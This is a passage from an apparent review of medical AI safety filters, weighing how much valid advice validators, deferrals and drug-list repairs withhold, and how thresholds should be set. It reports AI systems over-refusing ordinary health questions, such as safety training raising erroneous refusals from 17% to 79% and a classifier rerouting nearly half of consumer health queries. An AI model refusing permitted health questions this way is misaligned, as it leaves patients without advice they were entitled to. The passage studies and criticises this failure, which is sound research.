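In Ghafoor and colleagues' loop, it is hard to tell from pass rates alone whether trying again recovered valid advice or released more unsafe advice. If every later draft had the same 28% chance of passing as DeepSeek R1's first drafts, about 81% of the prompts would have passed within five attempts, but the reported figure was 94.2%. The feedback evidently made drafts more likely to pass, but without clinicians' judgments nobody knows how many of the revised answers gave better medical advice.

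Rao and colleagues have stronger evidence that feedback can work better than repeated sampling without it. When a model failed a mathematics problem twice, they showed it its faulty solution and the correct answer, and told it to find the error and write a corrected solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 22.2 on five sets of mathematics problems after training on the resulting examples, compared with 20.7 after training on examples picked from 16 attempts per problem. The 16-attempt method took several times as much computing.

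They needed a safeguard, however, because a model that knows the answer can invent reasoning to fit it. Their software removed the final answer from each corrected solution and had the model work it out again from the reasoning alone. If the result was different, it discarded the solution. A medical loop can't copy this method directly, because nobody has the correct answer for a new patient. It can give the model only the validator's objection, which may be wrong.

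A validator's mistaken rejection does more harm when the model is given the reason for it than when the model retries without feedback. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects a cephalexin draft because of one phrase. A retry without feedback may well recommend cephalexin again in wording that passes. If the model receives the message "cephalosporins are unsafe for this patient", it will probably drop the drug from every later draft. Feedback about a checkable fact, such as a recorded allergy or a maximum dose, carries less of this risk than a judge's general opinion that a draft is unsafe.

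## How much valid advice do safety filters withhold?

Very few studies count the good answers that a medical safety filter discards. In the most useful one, *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University tested language models that answer patients' questions before a colonoscopy. Their filter replaced each flagged answer with a deferral, a message telling the patient to contact a healthcare provider. Their system did not generate a new draft, so the results show the effect of rejection without regeneration.

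### A filter on colonoscopy advice

Patients preparing for a colonoscopy have to avoid certain foods for five days and drink a laxative solution at set times. Ohio State's medical center postpones about 20% of its colonoscopies and endoscopies because patients haven't read, understood or followed the instructions. A chatbot might help by answering patients' questions, but it is much less useful if it keeps telling them to call the hospital.

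Each of five language models played both the patient and an "AI Coach" in 250 dialogues of three to seven questions, with the full instructions in the coach's prompt. A physician, a medical resident and a medical student then rated the answers in 50 dialogues from each of four models (o3, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large). The fifth model, GPT-5.1, came out too late for human rating. The raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a rule about medication or fasting, or get the procedure canceled.

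Kaumenova and colleagues tried four language models as the validator and compared their verdicts with the experts' on 252 answers. The best was DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with the experts on 217 of them (86.1%). Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really contained an error, was 0.56, and its detection rate was 0.58. The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits all three figures:

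| | Released | Replaced with a deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 194 | 18 |
| Answer with an error | 17 | 23 |

Of the 41 deferrals, 18 (44%) would have replaced an answer that the experts considered correct. The same result looks much better as a false rejection rate, because 18 is only 8.5% of the 212 correct answers. The filter also cut the share of wrong answers among those the patient would see from 16% to 8%.

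The same arithmetic works for the other judges:

| Judge | Errors caught (of 40) | Correct answers flagged (of 212) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 18 |
| o3 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 38 |

The row for Llama assumes that the paper swapped Llama's precision and detection rate. The printed values imply 63 errors in the 252 answers, while the other three rows each imply 40 errors in the same answers.

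Llama catches two more errors than DeepSeek-R1 but discards twice as many correct answers. A developer who looked only at detection rates would still choose Llama. However, a statistical test found no significant difference among the four judges, so their ranking could change in a larger sample.

Some of the 18 false rejections would have made no difference to the patient. Raters found that the instructions lacked the information to answer 46 of 120 sampled questions (38%), such as whether the laxative would irritate a patient's ulcerative colitis. The right reply to these questions is already "contact your provider". If the 18 are typical, about seven fall into this group, and the other 11 or so would have withheld a real answer.

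DeepSeek-R1 also flagged some errors that were real but trivial. One answer described Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug, and another failed to say that instant ramen should contain low-fiber noodles. The experts accepted both answers despite these errors, but a deferral would have removed each answer entirely. The experts agreed with each other on only 82% of answers, so a different panel could well have produced a different count.

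The 23 patients whose wrong answers the filter caught also got no answer, even though the instructions may have contained one. Retrying could help. If every question had the average odds of each outcome and attempts were independent, allowing up to three attempts would raise the number of correct answers from 194 to about 231 and cut deferrals from 41 to about one, but wrong answers would rise from 17 to about 20. The gain would be smaller if some of the judge's mistakes are systematic.

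### Why strong models gain less

The filter cut Mistral Large's error rate from 31.9% to 10.8%, but cut o3's only from 6.5% to 5.2%. The table gives the number of answers with errors before and after filtering. The last column is an estimate, because Kaumenova and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the filter replaced for each model. The estimate assumes that DeepSeek-R1 flagged answers in this sample as often as it did across all 250 dialogues from the same model.

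| Model giving the answers | Answers with errors | Answers with harmful errors | Correct answers lost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 → 27 | 33 → 11 | 43 of 171 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 → 29 | 30 → 18 | 22 of 185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 → 15 | 9 → 8 | 20 of 227 |
| o3 | 15 → 12 | 10 → 9 | 18 of 216 |

For Mistral Large, the filter removed 53 errors and about 43 correct answers. For o3, it removed three errors, only one of them harmful, and about 18 correct answers. The estimates could easily be off by several answers, but not by enough to make the filter seem worthwhile for o3.

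A strong model makes fewer errors, so a filter has less to remove. The judge also caught a smaller share of o3's errors (20%) than of Mistral Large's (66%), probably because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. Mistral Large got the timing wrong in 10.4% of answers, compared with 0.4% for o3, and a judge can check a date against the instructions. It is harder to notice that an otherwise good answer never mentions the need for a driver. A stronger model also gives more correct answers, which the filter can wrongly reject.

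Switching from Mistral Large to o3 would have helped more than filtering Mistral Large's answers. Without the filter, o3 made fewer errors than Mistral Large did with it, and o3 deferred no correct answers.

The scoring partly explains even the weaker models' improvements. Kaumenova and colleagues didn't penalize false deferrals, so a filter that replaced every answer would have had an error rate of zero. They acknowledge this and conclude that their filter would probably be counterproductive with real patients.

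### Tests that reward refusal

Other tests have the same flaw, though less obviously. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to refuse harmful medical requests. This evidence is indirect because they changed the models themselves rather than filtering their drafts. They used CARES-18K, a set of prompts of which about a quarter are harmless and the rest harmful to varying degrees.

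After one round of training, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a medical model, rose from 0.57 to 0.81. Its rate of erroneous refusals rose from 17% to 79%. (This rate counts cautious answers to harmless prompts as well as outright refusals, so some of these users would have received useful information.)

A model that refused every prompt would get a safety score of about 0.75, because it would get full marks on the harmful three-quarters of the prompts and none on the rest. Llama-8B reached 0.71 after the same training, which is lower. The test includes harmless prompts, but too few to keep a model that refuses everything from scoring well. Safety training doesn't have to increase erroneous refusals, though, and they fell by as much as 44% in one of the Llama results.

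*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. With no external filter, the model gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them and scored 96.2 out of 100 for "safe helpfulness", which rewards responses that leave out the dangerous details but still offer sound guidance. With Llama-Guard in front of the model, unsafe responses fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3.

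The filter thus prevented about 17 unsafe responses and removed nearly all the guidance from the others. Someone planning to poison another person should get little guidance, but some of the questions concern suicide and overdose, and a bare refusal is a poor reply to someone at risk.

Most test sets made only of dangerous questions can't measure even this loss, because they score only whether the response was unsafe. They also contain no ordinary requests, so they can't measure how often a filter would block one. This is another reason Nasarian and colleagues' low block rates are weak evidence about false rejections.

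Such a set also cannot show what share of a filter's blocks would be mistakes in practice. Granite-Guardian, another filter in the same test, blocked about 97% of the dangerous questions and 3.8% of 1,000 harmless ones. If one in every thousand questions from real users were dangerous, the filter would block about 97 dangerous questions and 3,800 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so more than 97% of its blocks would be mistakes.

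OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only two of the 1,000 harmless questions, but it missed more than half of the dangerous ones. The harmless questions came from medical licensing exams, which don't resemble what patients type into a chatbot.

### Refusals of ordinary health questions

The highest published rate for questions that patients actually ask comes from a filter that was in public use for four days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This filter checks the question before the model drafts an answer. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a set of common health searches. The filter rerouted 243 (48.6%), and another 21 answers stopped partway through. Anthropic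 had put the rerouting rate at under 5% of sessions across all uses.

The rate of rerouting depended heavily on the topic. The filter rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" It also rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, while Fable 5 fully answered the same question about high blood pressure. The average rate across topics can therefore be low even when the filter reroutes nearly every question on one subject.

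But this doesn't measure lost advice, because Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record what Opus 4.8 said, and it may have answered all 243 questions well. A second capable model is surely a better fallback than "contact your doctor". The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying, since a patient could read the alarming part of an answer and never see the qualification.

The figure is also out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that an August update cut biology blocks by about 85%. Before that update, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded refusals on five of eight sets of biomedical questions, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%.

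In other tests, refusals are rare:

- In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused three of 610 mental health conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused ten. Opus 5's refusals were concentrated on psychiatric medication and on requests from clinicians about patient care.
- In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, which reached 2% in Zulu.

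*HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information. A reply that did not answer the main question but included some general facts would not count, so the refusal count could greatly understate the loss of advice.

Different systems also refuse different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of Adiniaev and colleagues' 500 questions and Fable 5's filter rerouted 243, but only 25 questions were in both groups. If both systems had been responding to real danger, the overlap should have been much greater.

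Models may also be able to avoid needless refusals without becoming less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave commands to a robotic health attendant. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and those that refused more of them were not significantly better at refusing harmful ones. This evidence is also indirect, because controlling a robot is very different from advising a patient.

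### Valid treatments that need a caveat

Validators may have particular trouble with treatments that are right for the patient but require caution. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 fictitious lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with four kinds of prompt each, whether the evidence supported the drug. In 60 cases, the correct label was "partially supported" because the drug suited the tumor but an oncologist needed to review the plan, for instance because the patient was very frail. The models missed this label in 83.3% to 100% of these cases, although every prompt explained what it meant.

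Ashrafi and colleagues call all of these failures "over-refusal", but the term is misleading because some of the drugs passed too easily. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o in its most accurate setup called 29 of the 60 drugs unsupported and 31 fully supported. A system that blocked the drugs it called unsupported would wrongly reject those 29 (48%) and let the other 31 reach the user without a needed warning.

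The paper's table is inconsistent with this account. It reports 97% precision for the "supported" label, which implies only about five wrong approvals across all 500 cases. If the table is right, GPT-4o labeled nearly all of the 60 drugs unsupported, and the false rejection rate for this kind of recommendation is close to 100%.

This setup scored 90.1 out of 100 on the safety scale that Ashrafi and colleagues devised. One part of the scale covers these 60 cases and gives full credit for any label except "supported", so a validator gains points by calling a valid drug unsupported.

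A program with fixed rules mislabeled only 6.7% of the 60 cases. Its real error rate is probably higher, because the same researchers wrote both the rules and the labels using the same criteria. The result still suggests that developers should let a validator release a draft with a warning attached, and check that it uses this option.

### How much harm do omissions cause?

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence on the harm missing advice can cause, although they tested AI systems with no added filter. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of consultations carried potential for severe harm, mostly from omissions, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Nearly all models had lower recall than precision, meaning they were more likely to leave out something the patient needed than to recommend something inappropriate.

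These figures suggest a rough test for a filter whose fallback contains no advice. If the flagged cases are as dangerous to neglect as the average case, the filter helps only if more than 37% of the answers it replaces could have caused severe harm. When only 5% of a model's answers could do so, the filter would have to be very selective to exceed that threshold. The test underestimates the benefit of a fallback that sends the patient promptly to a doctor.

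The omission counts may also be too high. Wu and colleagues concede that their automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up.

Clinicians can leave out valid advice when they review a model's answers. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases to manage with and without AI. Physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that it had made. Had they included all of these recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's. Studies of systems in which a clinician edits each answer should therefore measure recall after the editing.

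None of this evidence distinguishes advice that a model withholds from advice it lacks the knowledge to give. To tell them apart, Gringras presented 22 cases twice, once as a question from a patient and once as a consultation from a doctor. Models' coverage of actions likely to clash with their safety training was 13.1 percentage points lower in the patient version. Their coverage of other actions did not differ significantly.

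In the alprazolam case described earlier, Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist a dose-reduction schedule in all five runs but never gave one to the patient. The model clearly had the information, but it is harder to say whether the patient should have received it, because the reference answer itself describes ten days as too short for a safe full reduction.

The paired versions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap. Gringras designed the cases to create tension between safety and helpfulness, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The method would still suit a study of filters, because if a system gives a recommendation to a doctor but not to a patient with the same condition, developers know it was able to produce that advice.

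### What a study needs to report

Recall also depends on how many valid recommendations the model makes before any filter runs, and that number can be low. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conversations built from 32,155 guideline recommendations. The share of recommendations the models followed ranged from 21.8% for Llama3-8B to 63.2% for GPT-5.

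If a filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of GPT-5's correct recommendations, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 flagged correct answers in the colonoscopy test, recall would fall from 63.2% to about 57.8%. The filter would account for about five percentage points of the missing advice and the model for 37, but a reader couldn't tell from the final figure alone how much each contributed.

So a study needs a list of valid recommendations for each case, and the share that the model gives with no filter. It also has to report at least the following, which none of the studies above does in full:

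- **The rejection rate on harmless cases.** The cases should resemble what real users ask, in roughly the same proportions.
- **False rejections by type of recommendation.** An average doesn't show whether the losses are random or systematic.
- **Retries.** The study should give the number of attempts per case and say whether valid advice in a rejected draft reappeared in the one that passed. Losses of this kind are easiest to see when the recommendation is a list of drugs.
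- **Fallbacks.** The study should say how often users got one and what it told them. Technical failures need a separate count. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of Gringras's doctor prompts, which looks like refusal, but 85 of its 86 blank responses had simply hit the limit on output length.
- **Unsafe releases.** These have to come from the same system at the same threshold as the false rejections, because a developer can improve either number by making the other worse.

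## Should the filter reject the whole answer or only the faulty part?

Suppose a good answer contains eight valid recommendations, and the validator passes each one independently with a probability of 0.97. All eight pass 78% of the time (0.97⁸), so a filter that rejects whole answers would withhold all eight recommendations from the other 22% of patients on the first attempt, usually because of a single flagged item. A filter that deleted only the flagged items would deliver 97% of the recommendations.

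Longer answers are less likely to pass whole. At the same 0.97 per drug, a list of 27 drugs would pass whole only 44% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem if the validator's mistakes tend to cluster in a few answers.

If the mistakes are random, retrying would give 99% of patients a complete answer within three attempts. But if the validator always rejects certain recommendations for certain patients, the same 22% never get a complete answer. Deleting only the rejected recommendations would mean most of these patients lose one recommendation instead of eight.

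For the child with the abscess, deleting amoxicillin from the first draft would leave the emergency signs and the advice to see a dentist. Recall would be 50%, lower than for the azithromycin draft (75%) but higher than for the fallback (at most 25%). So it makes sense to retry first, and to send a draft without its faulty part only when the attempts run out.

### What deletion can break

Deleting the faulty part works only if the rest of the advice makes sense without it. If the filter removes the sentence that names amoxicillin but leaves "give it three times a day for five days", a parent may apply that schedule to another medicine.

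Mathematical solutions have the same problem. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir et al., 2025) shows a filter deleting one step of a solution while keeping a later step that relies on it. The paper's method maps which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it.

One recommendation in an answer may protect the patient from another. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, so doctors often add a stomach-protecting drug such as lansoprazole. If a validator deletes the lansoprazole because of a listed interaction, each remaining recommendation may still pass on its own, but the plan is more dangerous. The validator therefore has to score the shortened answer again as a whole.

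Rejecting the whole answer is better when the fault suggests that the model misinterpreted the case data. For example, if it processed a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, the dose that the filter flagged is probably not the only wrong one.

### Four ways to repair a list of drugs

The most detailed measurements of partial removal come from drug lists. Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, compared four ways of making a list meet a limit on drug-drug interactions. They used about 14,000 hospital visits from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and kept about a sixth for the final test.

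The scores came from FLAME, a language-model system that Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*. It scores 151 drugs by how well each seems to suit a given patient. Agarwal and colleagues kept these scores fixed so that all four methods worked from the same information.

Each method also had to return the same number of drugs for a given patient, 26.78 on average. Without this rule, a method could meet the limit just by recommending fewer drugs, as happened with an older system, *SafeDrug* (2021). Tightening the interaction limit used in its training from 8% to zero shrank the average list from 20.8 drugs to 13.8 and reduced the list's overlap with the recorded prescriptions from 0.525 to 0.420.

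The limit applies to the share of all possible pairs in the list that interact. A list of 27 drugs contains 351 pairs, so a limit of 8% allows about 28 interacting ones. The four methods work as follows:

- Greedy removal starts with the highest-scoring drugs. While the list is over the limit, it finds an interacting pair and removes the drug with the lower score. It then fills the empty places with the best-scoring drugs that keep the list within the limit.
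- Degree-aware removal instead removes the drug that interacts with the most others on the list, then fills the places in the same way.
- The swap method starts from the degree-aware list and tries exchanging each drug on it for each drug left out. It makes the exchange that raises the total score most without breaking the limit, and repeats until no exchange helps.
- Exact optimization considers the whole list at once and finds the one with the highest total score.

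In the exact method, xᵢ is 1 if drug i is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and sᵢ is the drug's score. The software maximizes

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₅₁x₁₅₁

subject to two conditions: the x's must add up to the required number of drugs, and the number of interacting pairs with both drugs on the list must not exceed the limit. A standard solver found a provably optimal list for every patient in the study.

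Removing one drug at a time can discard more than necessary, as an invented example shows. Drugs A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A interacts with both B and C, and no interactions are allowed. Greedy removal drops the lower-scoring drug in each interacting pair, so it drops B and then C, leaving only A with a total score of 0.9. Dropping A instead would have kept B and C, with a total of 1.5.

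Degree-aware removal gets this case right because A has the most interactions. But if B and C score only 0.3 and 0.2, it still drops A and keeps a total of 0.5, although A alone scores 0.9. Replacing either B or C with A can't fix this, because A also interacts with the one that remains. Exact optimization finds the better list in both cases.

### How many correct drugs the repairs lose

Before any repair, the average list contained about 15.2 correct drugs, meaning drugs that the patient's doctors had prescribed. The table shows what happened to them at the strict limit of 8%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

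| Method | Correct drugs removed | Correct drugs among the replacements | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.04 | 0.81 | 1.23 (8%) |
| Degree-aware | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 (5%) |
| Degree-aware with swaps | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.73 (5%) |
| Exact | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.56 (4%) |

Greedy removal was little better than removing drugs at random. About 53% of the drugs it removed were correct, compared with 57% of the drugs on the original list. With exact optimization, 40% of the removed drugs were correct.

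Fan and colleagues report an average of 23.43 recorded drugs per patient in this dataset. If the test patients had a similar average, recall was about 65% before the repair, 60% after greedy removal and 63% after exact optimization. The model's own omissions therefore lowered recall far more than either repair did.

Agarwal and colleagues' main measure was the Jaccard score, the number of drugs on both the recommended and recorded lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

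| Limit on interacting pairs | Greedy | Degree-aware | With swaps | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.4107 | 0.4155 | 0.4186 | 0.4207 |
| 10.0% | 0.3920 | 0.4035 | 0.4062 | 0.4112 |
| 8.0% | 0.3790 | 0.3937 | 0.3963 | 0.4027 |

Tightening the limit lowered the score even with the exact method, from 0.4207 to 0.4112 and then 0.4027, a fall of about 4% compared with 8% for greedy removal. The exact method did as well at a limit of 10% as greedy removal did at 13.6%, so a developer who switched to it could set a considerably stricter limit without losing overlap.

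Most of this improvement doesn't require an optimizer. At the strict limit, removing the drug with the most interactions recovered about 62% of the difference between greedy removal and the exact method. The exact method led swaps by only 0.0064 (95% confidence interval 0.0049 to 0.0078), but the lead held on a separate set of patients and with the scores expressed in three different ways.

The fixed list size probably makes all four methods look worse than they need to. Every removed drug had to be replaced, and nearly four in five replacements weren't in the patient's record. A real system could leave the slot empty or ask a pharmacist whether the patient needs a replacement.

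### What the drug study can't show

A recorded prescription may not be the correct treatment. *GRAIN* (2026), another study of drug recommendation, acknowledges that testing against recorded prescriptions counts a different drug as an error even when it is clinically better. Patients may have been better off without some of the "correct" drugs that the repairs removed.

The doctors' own prescriptions would often fail the strict limit, too. According to Fan and colleagues, 13.69% of drug pairs in the MIMIC-III prescriptions interact, so a system that copied them exactly would average well over 8%. Meeting the limit in this test therefore means losing some overlap with the doctors' prescriptions.

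The interaction list also gives a potentially fatal combination the same weight as a minor one. A drug list that meets the strict limit can still contain about 28 interacting pairs, any of which might be fatal. The interaction list doesn't account for dose, timing or kidney function either. It comes from TWOSIDES, a database built from voluntary reports of side effects, and *GRAIN* notes that it inherits the biases of those reports. Prescribers override most alerts based on interaction lists, as described earlier.

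The percentage of interacting pairs also depends on which drugs and interactions a study includes. *SafeDrug* used a different selection, and by its count only 8.08% of drug pairs in the MIMIC-III prescriptions interacted. A limit of 8% would be close to normal practice by that count, but much stricter than normal practice by Fan and colleagues' count.

Agarwal and colleagues state that their results don't establish clinical safety. They tested one source of scores on one database, so the size of the gap between methods could differ elsewhere. The reason for the gap is general, though, because a method that removes one drug at a time picks each removal without accounting for the later steps it will force.

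Exact optimization also has a weakness, because it treats scores as interchangeable. In the three-drug example, it drops A, the drug with the strongest support, because B and C have a higher combined score. Dropping A would be dangerous if it were the patient's only treatment for a life-threatening infection. A developer could prevent this by requiring certain drugs to stay on the list. For drugs that belong together, the developer could add a condition such as x(ibuprofen) ≤ x(lansoprazole), which allows ibuprofen only if lansoprazole is on the list. The study included neither kind of rule.

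### Changing a recommendation instead of deleting it

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMPA, a system that still uses greedy removal. One copy of a language model proposes a list of drugs and another criticizes it, for up to five rounds. A final stage then removes drugs with serious contraindications and the lower-scoring drug of each pair that breaks the interaction limit.

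In a test on 100 hospital stays, the final stage barely changed the interaction rate, which was 1.72% with it and 1.81% without it, probably because the earlier criticism had already removed most of the problems.

The criticism itself led to a greater loss of valid recommendations. Jiang and colleagues inspected the 23 cases where the system's recommendations overlapped least with the recorded prescriptions. In eight of them, the critic had warned of damage to the kidneys or liver, and the proposer had dropped a whole class of drugs instead of lowering the dose. The critic didn't flag the loss because its safety score was already at its maximum. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the system adjust doses as well as remove drugs.

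One of their published cases shows a better kind of repair. A 71-year-old patient had heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function. The critic flagged two drugs in the first draft, metformin (for diabetes) and ketorolac (a painkiller), because of the patient's kidneys. The proposer replaced them with insulin glargine and acetaminophen. Deleting the two drugs would have removed the same risk but might have left the patient's diabetes and pain untreated.

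To revise one part of an answer, the system has to know which part is faulty. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical validator trained to identify the harmful sentence, such as one that discourages a patient from seeking care because of the cost. If the fault is an omission, the validator marks where the missing warning belongs. A single score for the whole draft gives the model much less information about what to change.

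### When in doubt, keep or leave out?

A filter that checks an answer piece by piece also needs a rule for uncertain pieces. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested two opposite rules in *SafeLLM*. Their system answers clinicians' questions by quoting passages from a hospital guideline. It selects text from a source rather than checking a draft, but the decision about each sentence is similar.

In the LINES strategy, the software numbers the lines of the guideline and the model returns only the numbers of the relevant lines. The software then retrieves them, so the answer can't contain invented text, though the model can still choose the wrong lines. In the Safety strategy, the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question. It labels each sentence as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical for safety.

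Three clinicians rated answers from the open model gpt-oss-120b to 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital.

| Rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Only 51.0% of the Safety answers were "just right", and 16 of the 96 had a major omission, compared with none of the LINES answers. Yet the clinicians rated 85.4% of the Safety answers "very relevant", compared with 69.8% for LINES, so a test of relevance alone would have favored Safety even though it left out more.

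One question was about how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The Safety answer gave the main drugs but omitted lansoprazole, the advice on stomach and bowel side effects, and the cardiology follow-up. LINES included all the key elements. Lansoprazole is meant to make the rest of the treatment safer, even though the omitted items look secondary to the question.

The comparison doesn't show that line numbers are better than copied sentences, because the instructions also differed. The LINES prompt told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when unsure, while the Safety prompt asked for the smallest subset. A third strategy, COPY, also asked for a minimal set but used no safety labels. COPY and Safety answers both averaged 45 words, compared with 109 for LINES. COPY answers contained 85% of the expected medical terms, Safety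 answers 82%, and LINES answers 95%. The instruction to select a minimal set therefore seems to have caused most of the omissions, and the safety labels didn't prevent them.

The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. All three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and they agreed unanimously on completeness for only six of the 12 questions that all three rated.

Keeping every doubtful line makes answers longer, especially when the source document is long. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's LINES answers averaged 441 words. Its Safety answers averaged 91 words and contained slightly more of the expected medical terms (96% versus 94%). A doctor in a hurry could easily miss the important line among 441 words. The rule "include when unsure" works well for short protocols, but for long guidelines the system should first narrow down the relevant sections.

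A validator checking for dangerous advice can't safely keep every doubtful item, since a doubtful dose is much riskier than a doubtful line about follow-up. It could keep doubtful items that can do little harm, such as warning signs and referrals, and withhold or revise doubtful drugs and doses.

### Checking what the filter removed

A second check on the shortened answer may not reveal what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted single errors in clinical notes and tested whether language-model judges scored the faulty note below the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design, when content was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was omitted.

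Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't reliably detect omissions. Listing the facts from the consultation first and then checking the note for each one helped, but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

A deletion filter has an easier task because the software can record exactly what it removed. For each deleted item, the validator can then check whether any remaining advice depends on it and whether the patient needs a replacement. If lansoprazole was deleted but ibuprofen is still in the answer, a simple rule can catch the problem.

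## How should the threshold be chosen?

Developers have to choose a value for τ whether their filter blocks whole answers or single recommendations. Nasarian and colleagues use the same cutoff for every question, regardless of the stakes. A better starting point is how each outcome would affect the patient.

Suppose a valid answer leaves the patient better off than the fallback by an amount B, and an unsafe answer leaves the patient worse off than the fallback by an amount H. If a draft has a chance p of being unsafe, the expected gain from releasing it instead of the fallback is

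(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is positive when

p < B / (B + H)

If an unsafe answer does nine times as much harm as a valid answer does good (H = 9B), the break-even risk is 10%. The system should release a draft with an 8% chance of being unsafe and block one with a 12% chance. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the break-even risk falls to 1%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule for doctors in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). A doctor who isn't sure a patient has a disease should treat if its probability is above C / (C + B), where C is the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it and B is the benefit of treating one who does. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a matching rule for machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters. The machine should decline to classify a character, which engineers call the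 reject option, when the chance of a mistake is above a limit that depends on how harmful mistakes and refusals are.

### A better fallback justifies a stricter threshold

B and H both depend on the fallback, so a better fallback changes the right threshold even if the drafts stay the same. If a valid answer is worth 1 and an unsafe one −9, the break-even risk is (1 − f) / 10, where f is the value of the fallback.

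For the child with the abscess, f might be 0.5 if the fallback connects the parent to a dentist within the hour, which makes the break-even risk 5%. If the fallback is only the message "please contact a dentist" on a Friday evening, the child may get worse over the weekend, and f might be −1. The break-even risk then rises to 20%, because blocking the draft is itself harmful.

These values are invented, and they can't be determined by experiments on the validator. Someone has to judge how much worse it is to give a patient the wrong antibiotic than to leave them without any antibiotic for a weekend, preferably with advice from clinicians and patients.

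### The score has to mean a probability

The rule applies to a probability, but most safety scores aren't probabilities. A score of 0.90 in Han and colleagues' weighted sum doesn't mean that the draft has a 10% chance of being unsafe. To find out what it does mean, developers can label past drafts and count how many were unsafe at each score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 drafts:

| Safety score | Drafts | Unsafe | Risk |
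|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

With a break-even risk of 10%, τ should be 0.90. It should be 0.95 with the good fallback and 0.85 with the bad one.

Using the average risk instead would be a mistake. With τ at 0.85, 72 of the 900 released drafts (8%) would be unsafe, which is below a limit of 10%. But that average includes the safer drafts above 0.90. Between 0.85 and 0.90, 18% of drafts are unsafe, so releasing them does more harm than good.

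### When the system can try again

The break-even rule compares a draft with the fallback. While attempts remain, the system can also write another draft, so a draft that is better than the fallback may still not be good enough to accept.

Suppose a draft is worth 0.9 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.3, and −1 with probability 0.2. Each attempt subtracts 0.05 for delay and computing, and the fallback is worth 0. On the last attempt, the system should release a draft worth 0.5, because the only alternative is the fallback.

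With one attempt remaining, it should reject the same draft. The new attempt is worth

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.55

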